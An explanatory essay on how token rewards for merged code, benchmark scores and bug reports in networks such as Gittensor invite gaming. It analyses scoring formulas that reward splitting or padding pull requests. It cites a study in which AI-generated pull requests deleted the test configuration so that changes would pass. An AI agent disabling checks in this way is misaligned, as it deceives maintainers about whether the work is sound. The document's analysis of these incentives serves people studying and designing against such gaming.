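# How AI Agents Game Token Rewards for Code, Benchmark Gains and Bug Reports

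## How open development networks pay for code

Open development networks pay people for contributing to open source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and change. The payment often comes in crypto tokens, and a published rule, rather than a manager's judgement, decides who earns it. Contribution gaming means earning such a reward by meeting the rule without delivering the value the payer wanted. AI systems have made this easier to attempt because they can write a plausible change to a program in minutes, but someone still has to work out whether the change is any good.

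In January 2026, strangers began sending code to sbt, a build tool for the Scala programming language that one volunteer mostly maintains. The volunteer gradually worked out that a token network called Gittensor had put sbt on a list of projects and was paying people whose changes the project accepted, and later described this in *sbt and the miners of the wild west*. The volunteer, who guessed that the network paid around $100 per change, reviewed the code but had no interest in the tokens.

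### From issue to merge

A contribution usually starts with an issue, a public note on a project's page that describes a bug or asks for a feature. A contributor copies the code, edits the copy and opens a pull request, a proposal that the project adopt the edit. UT Austin's course slides *Pull requests* say that a pull request should carry "the evidence needed to decide it": why the change is needed, how the contributor tested it and what could still go wrong.

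The contributor does the work in this first stage, which used to take considerable effort because somebody had to understand unfamiliar code before changing it. A coding agent (an AI system that reads code, edits it and runs tools over many steps) can reduce that work to a short instruction and some computing time. *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, a post from GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open source code, describes the resulting imbalance, in which pull requests have become easy to create but not to review.

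Next, the project's automated tests run on the proposed change, usually on GitHub's machines and at no charge to the contributor. GitHub's standard machines are free for public projects. For private projects, GitHub bills the repository's owner, regardless of who started the run. Since April 2021, GitHub has required someone with write access to approve test runs for first-time contributors, so a newcomer's pull request can take up a maintainer's attention before any tests start.

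Then a maintainer reviews the change, and this work is the hardest to avoid. Tests catch only what somebody thought to test, so the reviewer has to work out what the change is for, what it might break and whether the project wants it. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with experience of code review and asked when they would accept a change that had passed its tests without requesting more explanation. For a refactor, which restructures code without being meant to change its behaviour, 52.3% were likely to accept a human's version and 19.7% an AI-generated one. The wording and order of the questions probably widened that gap, as Rahman and colleagues acknowledge, but barely half the respondents were likely to accept even a human's refactor without further explanation. In addition, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review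 since AI-authored ones became common.

Most of this review work is unpaid. In *Who pays for the next pull request review?*, Robertson (2026) points to an exception, the PHP Foundation, whose contractors reviewed or commented on 1,685 community pull requests in 2025. Software can also do some of the reading. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), a study of GitHub's Copilot reviewer, found that the tool reduced maintainers' mental load, but contributors responded by handing more of their pull requests to agents, and more pull requests failed.

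The last step is the merge, in which the maintainer adds the change to the project. The contributor can then leave, while the project has to repair the code when it breaks. Review effort can also be wasted before a merge. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) covers 33,707 pull requests written by agents. Of these, 28.3% merged instantly, while others stalled because the submitter stopped responding once a reviewer asked for changes.

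MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that Flue and tldraw now refuse outside pull requests and have their own agents write the changes instead.

### How Bittensor turns work into money

Gittensor runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that issues tokens to people who supply digital work. Bittensor consists of subnets, which Bittensor's *The network* defines as independent markets, each with its own task, scoring rule and token. A subnet's owner writes the scoring rule, miners submit work, and validators score the miners. The term "miner" comes from Bitcoin, but Gittensor's miners send pull requests. At the end of each cycle, the chain combines the validators' scores, giving more weight to validators with more tokens at stake. The result determines each miner's share of the newly issued tokens, called emissions. The owner receives 18% of a subnet's emissions, the miners 41% and the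 validators 41%, according to Bittensor's *Network Participants*.

Bittensor's founders, Rao, Steeves and colleagues, predicted in *BitTensor* (2021) that most participants would choose scores that raised their own rank, and that small groups, or "cabals", would collect tokens by vouching for one another. To counter this, they proposed paying far more to participants whom the majority of the network trusts. In their model, this defeats any group holding less than half of the stake. It protects against false scores, but not against a scoring rule that measures the wrong thing, even if every validator applies it honestly.

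Gittensor's validators can rely on project maintainers' decisions to merge code instead of judging it themselves. In one published version of the project's README, each miner provides a GitHub access token, which validators use to confirm who owns the account and to look up which of the miner's pull requests listed projects have merged. A formula turns those merges into a score. The maintainers who decide whether to merge may have no connection with the network. *What Two Ventura Labs Subnets Reveal About Where Bittensor Is Heading*, an article on the trade blog TAO Daily, reports that Gittensor has since narrowed its list from roughly 4,000 projects to 10 and now allows a share of the reward to go to whoever decides on the pull requests.

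Miners receive their pay in the subnet's own token, which Bittensor calls alpha. To spend it they first swap it for TAO, the token of the whole network, in a pool that holds some of each. The price of one alpha is the pool's TAO divided by its alpha:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\tau_{\text{in}}}{\alpha_{\text{in}}}$$

Bittensor's *Understanding Subnets* gives the example of a pool with 1,000 TAO and 16,000 alpha, where one alpha is worth 0.0625 TAO. A miner who had earned 160 alpha could swap it for a little under 10 TAO, because there are fees and the sale itself lowers the price, and then sell the TAO for dollars.

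The sbt maintainer tried to trace Gittensor's money. The subnet was reportedly drawing 41.38 TAO a day, then worth $9,548. The miners' 41% share comes to about $117,000 over thirty days, close to the $116,000 monthly pool that Gittensor advertised, though *sbt and the miners of the wild west* warns that its author could not confirm the figures. The dollar amounts also change with the price of TAO, which fell 10.9% in a single day in November 2026, as Brooks (2026) recorded in *TAO’s 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit*. A subnet's share of new TAO also depends on the market price of its alpha, so the pool grows when traders think well of the subnet, regardless of what the maintainers who receive the code think of it.

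### Four things that networks pay for

A payment rule must be based on something observable, so it rewards a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the payer wants. Contribution gaming exploits the differences between the two.

| What earns the payment | The proxy | The value wanted |
|---|---|---|
| A merge | A maintainer merged the pull request into an eligible project | Software that works better for the people who use it |
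| A benchmark score | The result on a set of evaluation tasks | Ability that carries over to other tasks |
| A package's apparent use | How many other packages list it as something they need, and how prominent those packages are | Working software that really relies on it |
| A valid bug report | A reviewer's finding that the report describes a genuine security flaw | Fewer flaws that an attacker could exploit |

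Gittensor is the main example of payment for merges, but the idea also appears outside Bittensor. Ergo Platform's *GitCircles and Ergo* describes a scheme that pays for merged changes, with higher rewards for larger and more technical ones. The project's owners have two weeks to dispute a reward before it is paid.

Payment for benchmark scores suits work that a machine can grade. On the subnet OpenRoboto, miners take a shared model for controlling robots, train it further and submit the result, which the network tests on simulated tasks. A submission that beats the current model replaces it, and its miner receives the emission. Macrocosmos' *Subnet 37 Incentive Mechanism* describes a similar contest for fine-tuned models that rewards whoever scores best on the competition's criteria. In both cases, payment depends on the score, though the payer hopes for a model that is better in general.

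The tea protocol pays software developers according to how much other software seems to depend on their packages. Of the four, reporting security flaws has the longest history as paid work. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) defines a bug bounty as a programme that pays people who report vulnerabilities. The data-transfer tool curl ran one until the end of January 2026.

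These payments differ in who or what measures the work. A program can easily compute a benchmark score or count dependencies, so the network can send tokens without anyone looking at the work. People review merges and bug reports and can notice when something is wrong, but their time is the first resource to run out when submissions flood in.

### Gaming, sybil submissions and churn

Specification gaming is satisfying the literal measure of a task while missing its purpose. For example, if a project accepts only changes that pass its tests, a submitter might delete the configuration that runs them. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found this case among 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as AI slop, meaning low-quality generated work. They read it as a possible sign that somebody had lost control of an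 agent. Specification gaming is called contribution gaming when there is a reward for the contribution.

Sybil submissions come from one actor posing as many, to evade a limit or collect several rewards. A miner limited to a few open pull requests could register ten GitHub accounts and open a few from each. Gittensor has tried to discourage this by ignoring accounts less than 180 days old, and it gives a score of zero to miners found sharing one account.

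Low-value churn is change that counts as activity and takes review time but improves the software little or not at all. Reformatting a file that already worked is a typical example. Raskin and colleagues found 92 pull requests that maintainers had rejected as pointless, including edits to code the project had already deprecated.

These can occur together, as when one person uses several accounts to send reformatted files to a network that pays per merge. They can also occur without payment, and the data from Raskin and colleagues don't show that anyone was paying for the pull requests they studied.

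Maintainers can rarely tell honest but poor work from an attempt to game the rewards, because the difference lies in the submitter's intent. A newcomer who misreads a bug and sends a wrong fix wastes a reviewer's time but does not exploit a rule, and GitHub holds that most contributors act in good faith. A count of bad pull requests therefore measures the burden on a project but is a poor guide to how many people were gaming it.

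People who write malware want to harm or rob those who run the software, rather than earn a contribution reward. Malware also tends to arrive by a different route. Chiang points out that the malicious releases in the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, two well-known attacks on open source software, came from developer accounts that their projects already trusted. In the slop study, maintainers said they suspected malicious code in only 3 pull requests.

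### Scripts, people with AI tools, and agents acting alone

A script follows fixed instructions and sends the same kind of change wherever it runs. Dependabot, a familiar and mostly welcome example, proposes updates when a project relies on an outdated package. Scripts can flood a network without any AI. Researchers can often recognise established scripts by their account names, which is how *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how widely GitHub projects use coding agents, filters them out.

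A person using AI tools chooses the task, has a model write some or all of the code, and decides whether to submit it. They may check the code thoroughly or only glance at it. An agent acting alone goes from the issue to the pull request, and a maintainer is the first person to see the result. *Agent or Human?* (2026) describes current systems that complete this whole process with little human input.

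Most public records don't show whether an agent acted alone or a person used AI tools. GitHub shows which account opened a pull request, but *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) notes that developers often submit an agent's code under their own names. Voluntary disclosure helps little. In the slop study, 13.9% of the pull requests included an upfront statement that the author had used AI. Even the standard research data is partly mislabelled. *AgenTag* (2026) reports that in AIDev, a large collection for studying coding agents, at least 5% of the pull requests labelled "human" contain an admission by their authors that an agent helped.

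The classifier in *AgenTag* identifies undisclosed AI authorship from the text of a pull request with an F1 score of 0.85, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. But neither knowing that an agent wrote the code nor seeing an agent's name on the account reveals whether a person chose the task, read the change or submitted it. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) note that even when an AI both wrote and reviewed the code in their data, people may have been involved in ways that the records do not show.

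It is no easier to tell how much of the work on the paid networks is done by AI. The sbt maintainer suspected that most of the miners, including the skilled ones, were using AI assistance. TAO Daily reports that Gittensor requires miners to get 80% of their pull requests merged before they earn anything. It argues that this forces people and agents to work together, because miners who submitted unsupervised spam would soon fall below that rate. Both are informed impressions, with no counts to support them.

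## What incentive theory predicts when submissions cost almost nothing

The decision to send a pull request or a bug report can come down to a small sum. This holds even when an agent wrote the submission, because the reward goes to whoever runs the agent. Suppose that a submission costs *c* to prepare and send, counting the sender's time and any computing. A reviewer accepts it with probability *p*, in which case it earns a reward *R*. If the reviewer rejects it, the sender forfeits a deposit *d*, which may be zero. The sender's average gain is

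$$pR - c - (1-p)d$$

and somebody who cares only about money will submit whenever this is positive.

The figures in the table are illustrative, although the $100 reward matches the sbt maintainer's guess about Gittensor. An acceptance rate of 5% is also plausible, since *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) reports that the share of valid submissions to curl's bug bounty had dropped to about 5% by July 2025.

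| | Careless submission | Careful submission |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance (*p*) | 5% | 80% |
| Cost to the sender (*c*) | $1 | $40 |
| Average gain without a deposit | $4 | $40 |
| Average gain with a $4.21 deposit | about $0 | about $39 |
| Review time per acceptance, at 30 minutes a review | 10 hours | 37.5 minutes |

Without a deposit, a submission is worth sending when its chance of success, *p*, is greater than its cost divided by the reward, *c*/*R*. If the reward is $100, a contributor who has to put in $40 of work needs a chance above 40%, which takes some idea of what the project wants. If a submission costs $1, any chance above 1% is enough. A careful submission with a 40% chance still earns ten times as much on average as a careless one with a 4% chance, but ten careless ones also bring in $40 on average, and an agent can write them in minutes.

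The deposit removes the careless sender's gain only if it exceeds (*pR* − *c*)/(1 − *p*), which is 4/0.95, or about $4.21. The careful contributor loses the deposit only one time in five, which costs an average of 84 cents per submission.

A deposit can also shift checking from the organisation to the sender. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models bug hunters who can spend time confirming a finding before they report it. A valid finding earns the same bounty whether confirmed or not, and an invalid one costs the hunter nothing. Hunters therefore profit most by not checking, while the organisation pays to process every report. With a deposit, checking a draft saves the sender (1 − *p*)*d* on average, or $4 in the careless case. A sender who could test a draft for $2 would test them all, discard nineteen in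 twenty and submit the valid one. If a proper test took an expert half an hour, the sender would probably give up instead.

Senders act on what they believe their chances are, which may be far from their true chances. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) cites a survey of authors at a computer science conference that accepted about 25% of papers. Their median estimate of their own chances was 70%. A sender with a 5% chance who believes it is 25% will keep submitting until the deposit passes $32.

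Hurdles also drive away people whose work the payer wants. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models security researchers and attackers racing to find the same flaws. Deposits and demands for proof raise costs for researchers but not for attackers, who never file reports. In the main calibration, a higher hurdle cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If handling reports cost the software vendor nothing, the higher hurdle raised its total costs by 9%, because attackers found more flaws first. The hurdle lowered the vendor's total costs only when handling reports was expensive enough for the saving to outweigh the extra damage. A project that pays for merges isn't in a race with attackers, so it has less to lose from a hurdle, but it can still lose good contributors.

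### Who pays for the review

The sender's calculation leaves out the reviewer's time. At a 5% acceptance rate, a project spends ten hours reviewing twenty submissions for each one it accepts. Economists call this an externality, a burden that falls on somebody other than the person who causes it. In *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) compare reviewers' time to a shared pasture, where each herder gains by adding another animal and all of them bear the damage from overgrazing.

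Counting the reviewer's time changes which submissions are worth having. If that time is worth $60 an hour, each half-hour review costs $30. Let *V* be the value of an accepted change to the people who use the software. The reward doesn't affect the overall gain or loss because it only moves money from the payer to the sender. A careless submission is therefore worthwhile overall only if 5% of *V* exceeds $31, so *V* must be more than $620. For a careful submission, *V* must be more than $87.50. If accepted changes are worth $200 each, careless submissions earn money for the sender but produce a net loss overall.

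One remedy is to charge senders for the review. At $30 a submission, the careless sender would lose $26 on average and the careful contributor would still make $10. Schechter, an early theorist of markets for security flaws, proposed that testers pay the cost of processing their reports. Laszka and colleagues object that the charge would stop many testers from reporting at all. A $4.21 deposit is easier to afford, but it only discourages careless senders and does not cover the cost they impose, since nineteen forfeited deposits come to $80, against $600 of review time.

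Accurate submissions can overload reviewers too. Baltes and colleagues quote Linus Torvalds's complaint that the Linux kernel's security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because people running the same AI tools kept reporting the same bugs. Those reporters could not easily know how many others had found the same bug.

The acceptance rate can also change with reviewers' workload. Tired reviewers make more mistakes, and some of those mistakes favour weak work. If a careless submission's chance of acceptance rose from 5% to 10%, its average gain would rise from $4 to $9, which would attract more submissions and tire the reviewers further. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) describes the same loop in scientific publishing. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) adds that journals can't attract more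 reviewers by raising wages, because they generally don't pay any. Most open source maintainers are also unpaid.

When submissions are easy to produce, they are also harder to judge without a close reading. Achim's *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models this problem in peer review. As long as ambitious papers are hard to write, an editor can treat one as a sign of an able author. When writing becomes easy, weaker authors can imitate stronger ones, and reviewers must spend time telling them apart. Beyond a certain point, making writing even easier leaves the amount of verified knowledge flat or reduces it, even if the editor responds as well as possible. If the editor could observe quality directly, easier writing would do no harm and might help. Code may therefore suffer less than science, since automated tests reveal some of its quality.

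Automated review is only a partial solution. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) finds that AI screening shortens a journal's queue only if it saves more reviewing time than the extra submissions take up. Screening for errors will not remove papers that are correct but trivial. The equivalent in software is low-value code changes that pass every test.

### Merged code and later maintenance

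An accepted change can be good in some ways and poor in others, which the accept-or-reject decisions discussed so far don't capture. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which the payer can measure only some parts of the work. In its main model, workers divide limited attention among tasks, so strong pay for the measured part draws effort away from the rest.

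In their example, a builder is working on a house. The owner can easily see whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for that sum and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and care, so the owner can ask for a sensible mix. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead the builder to put all the effort into speed.

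If the unmeasured work matters but is not essential, a smaller bonus can be best. Ignoring risk, the formula for the bonus reduces to

$$\alpha = B_1 - sB_2$$

where *B*₁ is the value to the payer of a little more measured work, *B*₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and *s* is the amount of unmeasured work that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. If an hour spent on new features is worth $100 and displaces half an hour of upkeep worth $120 an hour, the bonus should be $40.

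In software, a network can detect a merge but not whether the contributor considered unusual cases, kept the code readable or will come back to fix it next year. Rewarding merges encourages contributors to move on to the next merge or split one change into several.

This problem is worse when workers don't own what they work on. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare workers who use a firm's equipment with contractors who own theirs. Tying pay closely to output can work for the contractors, because they bear the loss if they neglect the equipment. Employees don't bear it, so in the model the firm should pay them a fixed wage. Gittensor's miners are paid like the contractors but don't own the code they work on, and the value of their tokens hardly depends on the condition of sbt's code.

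It is less clear that a fixed payment would help. In the model, a fixed payment works because people will do some of the job without a bonus, but strangers who found sbt on a list of paying projects might leave. Coding agents also weaken the assumption that attention is scarce, since an agent can write tests and documentation along with a feature. But somebody still has to ask for them, and the reward gives the contributor no reason to unless reviewers insist. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that factories that pay by the piece, which face the same problem, often monitor quality closely, and the equivalent for a software project is more review.

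### When an extra account pays for itself

A project can limit how many submissions each person sends instead of charging for them. Lawford shows that a project with such a limit can benefit from cheap drafts. Suppose that the values of drafts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a contributor can rank their own drafts correctly but may send only two. The two they send have an average value of 0.86 if they have ten to choose from and 0.985 if they have a hundred. The reviewer reads the same number of drafts but gets better ones. A fee that reduced submissions to the same total could price some contributors out.

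A per-sender allowance works only if nobody can get a second one. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues that limits on papers per author, without penalties for bad papers, may mostly change whose names appear on them. On an open network, a sender can get another allowance without involving anyone else, by creating a fake identity.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) shows how hard it is to stop one person from posing as many. Without a central authority that ties each identity to a single person, a network can test newcomers directly, for example with a computing puzzle, or rely on existing members to vouch for them. Someone with ten times the computing power of the weakest legitimate member can solve ten puzzles at once and pass as ten people. If the network doesn't test everyone at the same time, one machine can solve puzzles for any number of identities in turn. Vouching fails once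 an attacker has enough identities to meet the requirement, because they can then vouch for any number of new ones. The paper concludes that only unrealistic conditions, such as members having nearly equal resources, would close these gaps in a large network. A network that relies on GitHub accounts does have a central authority, but its protection depends on how well GitHub checks identities.

An attack can be possible without being profitable. *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack* expresses this as a ratio: an attack is worthwhile when the value of its goal, divided by the cost of an identity, exceeds a critical level that differs from system to system. For a limit on submissions per account, the condition follows from the sender's sum. Let *g* be the average gain from one submission, *L* the number that each account may send per month, and *T* the number of months before somebody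 closes the account. An extra account that costs *a* to obtain is worth having when

$$TLg > a$$

An account that makes five submissions a month and earns $4 on each brings in $20 a month. An account that costs $15 earns back its price within the first month, while one that costs $100 has to last more than five months to make a profit. According to *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023), much of the earlier theory assumed that identities cost nothing. Under that assumption, a limit on submissions per account fails whenever careless submissions make any profit.

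Lowering the limit reduces what each account earns, but it also restricts honest contributors, who have only one account. A minimum account age adds little burden for somebody who registers a hundred accounts, because they can all age at the same time. Closing accounts sooner helps by shortening *T*. A deposit large enough to reduce *g* to zero works however many accounts the sender has, because each submission then earns nothing.

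The same reasoning applies to voting. Li and Dahmani (2023), in *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?*, prove that if joining doesn't use up something scarce, an attacker can satisfy any rule that only counts identities. Bittensor avoids this among validators by weighting them by stake, so splitting a stake between two accounts gains no influence. This weighting doesn't stop a miner from posing as several miners.

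### Contests that pay only the leader

Benchmark contests use a score instead of a reviewer, and many pay only the best entry. Rao and colleagues criticised such contests when they proposed Bittensor, arguing that a single measure favours narrow specialists and discards everything that isn't currently the best. Subnets such as OpenRoboto work this way anyway.

If entrants can download the leading model, copying it may pay better than original work. Suppose the leader earns $10,000 a month, and training a better model from scratch costs $5,000 and succeeds 40% of the time. If a lead lasts two months, each attempt gains $3,000 on average. Now suppose others can copy the leader's model and adjust it slightly for $50, with a 10% chance of taking first place, perhaps by luck in the evaluation. Each copy gains $950 on average over a month. If copying cuts the typical lead to one month, training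 from scratch loses $1,000 on average, and fewer people will attempt it.

Publishing a large improvement also gives every rival a better starting point, so a developer can earn more by releasing it in parts. A developer whose model scores 76 when the current leader scores 70 might submit a version that scores 71 and hold back the rest until somebody overtakes it. The risk is that a rival jumps past 76 in the meantime. If the contest instead pays a fixed prize for each new record, the developer has even more reason to split the improvement, because six one-point records earn six prizes.

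*Incentive-based integration of useful work into blockchains* (Amar and Zilpa, 2018) defines a "suboptimal solution adversary" as a miner who knowingly posts an inferior or intermediate answer. A system allows this if the miner suffers no bad consequences for it. The paper also describes an adversary who posts problems they have already solved. Either adversary could exploit an earlier design that rewarded any improvement on past solutions, winning repeatedly without doing the computation. In software, the equivalent of posting a solved problem would be to introduce a bug, report it and collect the reward for fixing it.

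Contest designers can make these strategies less profitable. In Li and Dahmani's design, miners commit to their models before the test data is released, so they can't tune a model to the test or copy a rival's entry after seeing its score. They can still copy each other between rounds if the models are public. If rewards are proportional to the size of an improvement, six small steps earn the same as one large step that adds up to the same gain. Requiring entrants to beat the leader by a minimum margin blocks many copies that would otherwise win by luck, but it also sets the smallest slice of an improvement worth releasing.

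### Reputation, pride and reviewers' mistakes

People also contribute for reasons other than money. Oyama and colleagues count a gain in reputation alongside the bounty, which has the same effect as a larger *R*. Reputation can also work like a deposit, since a contributor who uses their real name and hopes to find a job risks more with a bad submission than someone with a throwaway account. Pride in the work can lead people to send careful changes even when the expected payoff is negative.

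Reviewers are also less consistent than a single *p* implies. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of 9,942 bug reports, found that nearly identical reports could receive different outcomes and that reporters with better reputations had slightly more success. This makes one well-regarded account more valuable than several new ones, but the account's reputation could also help its owner get weaker work accepted.

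The sum also leaves out what happens after a rejection. Fourie (2026) points out in *The Price of Submission* that authors send rejected papers to other journals, so a fee reduces the total demand for reviewers only if it leads some authors to give up sooner or choose journals that need fewer reports. Likewise, a miner rejected by one project can try another on the list.

The evidence on how strongly people respond to money is mixed. Oyama and colleagues cite an estimate from HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, that the supply of reports responded only weakly to bounty size. But *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) found that veteran researchers reported more high-value flaws after Google raised its rewards. The Google study covers human effort in 2024, before AI bug-hunting tools were widely available.

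The sum predicts that a smaller reward drives out careful contributors first. If *R* falls from $100 to $50, the careful contributor breaks even while the careless one still makes $1.50. Careless submissions remain profitable until the reward drops below $20. Bug bounty records can be used to test this, because the share of valid reports should fall when a programme cuts its reward. If reports keep arriving after a programme stops paying, reputation or something else must be attracting them.

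Account records can show whether the number of new contributors jumps when a project introduces a limit per account. Comparing paid and unpaid contributors could show whether those paid per merge return less often to repair their code, if the comparison accounts for differences in skill and choice of project. In contests that pay only the leader, winning entries should often closely resemble the previous winner and beat it by little more than the required margin.

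## What published scoring formulas reward

Gittensor publishes the code that scores its miners, so anyone can work out which code changes pay best before writing any. The formulas are good evidence of what a self-interested miner should do, but not of how many miners did it. Gittensor revised its rules at least three times between December 2025 and May 2026. The early versions made it profitable to split work into small pieces, and a revision that penalised padding made splitting far more profitable.

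Miners share one pool of emissions, so when a miner doubles a score by rearranging the same work, most of the extra money comes out of other miners' shares.

### December 2025: points for changed lines

In December 2025, a miner's score was the sum of the scores of their recently merged pull requests. The README of Gittensor's code repository, entrius/gittensor, gives the score of one pull request as

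$$S = w_{\text{repo}} \cdot \beta_{\text{issue}} \cdot \sum_{f} w_{\text{lang}}(f) \cdot \frac{c_f}{C} \cdot c_f^{0.75}$$

where *c*<sub>f</sub> is the number of lines added or deleted in file *f*, and *C* is the total for the whole pull request. The weight *w*<sub>lang</sub> is higher for languages such as C++ and Rust. The project's weight, *w*<sub>repo</sub>, depends on factors such as its stars, forks and number of contributors, and β<sub>issue</sub> is a bonus for resolving an issue.

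Before these weights, a change to a single file scores the number of changed lines to the power 0.75, so a change of 1,000 lines scores about 178. According to the README, the exponent is meant to hinder miners who inflate their line counts. Doubling the length of a change raises its score by 68% instead of 100%, but padding still raises the score if a maintainer merges it. Rewriting a line also counts twice, as a deletion and an addition, so reformatting 500 lines scores as much as writing 1,000 new ones.

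Under the same exponent, splitting a one-file change into *k* equal pull requests multiplies its total score by *k*<sup>0.25</sup>. Ten pull requests of 100 lines each score about 316 in total, 78% more than one pull request of 1,000 lines.

Splitting a pull request raises the score even more when the change touches several files, because the formula weights each file's score by its share of the pull request. If a change touches ten files, with 100 lines in each, every file contributes a tenth of 31.6 points, so the whole pull request scores 31.6, the same as a change to one 100-line file. If the miner submits each file separately, the total is 316. A contributor who keeps the ten files together so that the reviewer can see how they fit loses nine-tenths of the available points.

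Miners also had a shared interest in volume, because Gittensor released a larger percentage of the available emissions as their combined number of changed lines and the number of projects they contributed to grew. The README mentions no exponent for the line total. TAO Daily's *Ventura Labs Steps Into the Builder's Arena, Acquires Two Bittensor Subnets*, about the company that took over Gittensor, also described the subnet's output in lines of code, reporting over 200,000.

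The December formula in the README has no term for code quality or originality, and its closest measure of impact is the bonus for resolving an issue. In the trade press, however, TAO Daily's *Gittensor Pays Developers for Contributing to Open Source Projects on Bittensor* says that "AI validators" look at a change's impact, code quality and originality. A separate "uniqueness" multiplier counts how many different projects a miner contributes to, which encourages miners to move on to unfamiliar code, where their work probably needs more review.

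### January 2026: points for dense code

By January 2026, Gittensor had stopped scoring raw line counts. *sbt and the miners of the wild west* quotes the new rule, which relies on a parser called Tree-sitter. The parser turns a program into a syntax tree, in which each node stands for a function, a loop or some other piece of code. Gittensor's software awards points for the code in the change and adds them up into a token score, *T*. Comments earn nothing. If the change has *L* lines in total, its base score is

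$$30 \cdot \min\left(\frac{T}{L},\, 3\right) + 30 \cdot \min\left(\frac{T}{2000},\, 1\right)$$

The first term rewards density, the number of token points per line, up to a cap of 3. The second is a size bonus that stops growing at a token score of 2,000.

A change of 1,000 lines with a token score of 3,000 has a density of 3, which earns 90 points. It also receives the full bonus of 30, for a base score of 120. Splitting it into ten changes of 100 lines, each with a token score of 300, raises the total to 945, because each one still has a density of 3 and earns 90 points, plus a bonus of 4.5.

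The table compares the two rules before any multipliers. It assumes that each pull request has one file, the original code has a density of 3, and comment lines count towards *L*. The columns use different units, so values can only be compared within a column.

| What the miner sends | December 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One change of 1,000 lines | 178 | 120 |
| Ten changes of 100 lines | 316 | 945 |
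| One change of 100 lines | 31.6 | 94.5 |
| The same 100 lines plus 100 lines of comments | 53.2 | 49.5 |

The new rule made padding with comments counterproductive. Adding 100 lines of comments to a small change would have raised its score by 68% in December but cut it almost in half in January. However, splitting a change into ten pieces now multiplied its total score by 7.9, up from 1.8. Density is a ratio, so it stays the same when a miner cuts a change into similar pieces, and each piece earns the full payment for density.

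Padding with code can still raise the score if the extra code is denser than the rest. For example, a 100-line fix with a token score of 14 has a base score of 4.4. Adding 20 unnecessary lines with one token point each raises the density from 0.14 to 0.28 and the base score to 9.0. A reviewer might object to the extra lines, but the formula doesn't measure whether lines are necessary.

### April 2026: what miners' changes looked like

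Ordinary code has a density far below 3, a value chosen for easy arithmetic. In April 2026, *weights* (anderdc, 2026), a proposed change to Gittensor's scoring code, reported a median density of 0.14 across 2,958 scored pull requests. With January's constants, a 1,000-line change of that density has a base score of 6.3, but splitting it into ten 100-line pieces raises the total to 44.1, seven times as much.

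Gittensor had already lowered the density cap to 1.5 by then, and only 14 of the pull requests, or 0.5%, reached it. When anderdc inspected them, they were trivial edits of four to nine lines, with the same base score, 37.7, as substantial changes of more than 100 lines. January's constants would have given any change at the cap at least 45, so Gittensor must have adjusted other parts of the formula too.

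The remedy was to lower the cap again, to 1.15. An edit at the cap had been earning almost eleven times the density payment of a median pull request, and the new cap reduced this to about eight times. Edits at the cap were rare, so there is little sign that miners were exploiting it on a large scale. The data don't show how often miners split larger changes into pieces, because a piece can have the same density as the whole.

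anderdc also considered raising the minimum token score that a pull request needs. A minimum of 10 would have excluded 42.5% of all the scored pull requests, mostly legitimate bug fixes, in order to remove about eight trivial ones. A good bug fix is often only a few lines long, so a minimum size hits honest contributors much harder than people gaming the rule.

The points for each kind of code also create incentives. Before the April change, a function declaration in some languages earned a structural bonus of 2.5, while a loop earned 0.5. The change reduced the function bonus to 2.0, but miners could still add points by wrapping code in unnecessary functions. Code in test files counted for a twentieth as much as other code. This prevents miners from earning easy points with many generated tests, but it also gives them almost nothing for tests that a reviewer would want. If lines in test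 files count towards *L*, adding tests to a change would even lower its score.

Gittensory, a GitHub app, helps miners rank and check possible contributions before they open a pull request. Its public comments leave out information about scoring and rewards, so maintainers don't see that part of the analysis.

### Whether bigger changes paid more

In *shutting down the goldmine* (April 2026), the sbt maintainer eed3si9n complained that Gittensor paid miners according to the size of a pull request, "so the bigger the better". This fairly described the December rule, under which a 1,000-line change to a single file scored 5.6 times as much as a 100-line one.

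The complaint was mostly out of date by April. Under January's constants, writing ten times as much code of the same density raises a pull request's score by 27% at a density of 3, and by 43% at the median density that anderdc found. A miner would earn far more by splitting the same code into ten pull requests. The complaint also conflicts with the April scores, in which trivial edits at the cap scored as well as changes of more than 100 lines.

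Bigger changes could still be the better choice if the limit on open pull requests restricts a miner more than the time it takes to write code does. The miner then benefits from getting more points per pull request, and the size bonus and unnecessary dense code both help. eed3si9n also made the broader point that miners had little reason to keep a change small or clean because they wouldn't have to maintain it. That holds for every version of the formula, because none has a term for how easy the code will be to maintain.

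### What the penalties stop and what they miss

Under the January rule, Gittensor multiplied the base score by factors for the project, a linked issue, the number of open pull requests, the age of the merge, the variety of projects and the miner's record. It then subtracted collateral for pull requests that were still open. The most detailed published values are the May 2026 defaults in anderdc's *feat(validator): per-repo scoring config + mirror-side since windows* (2026).

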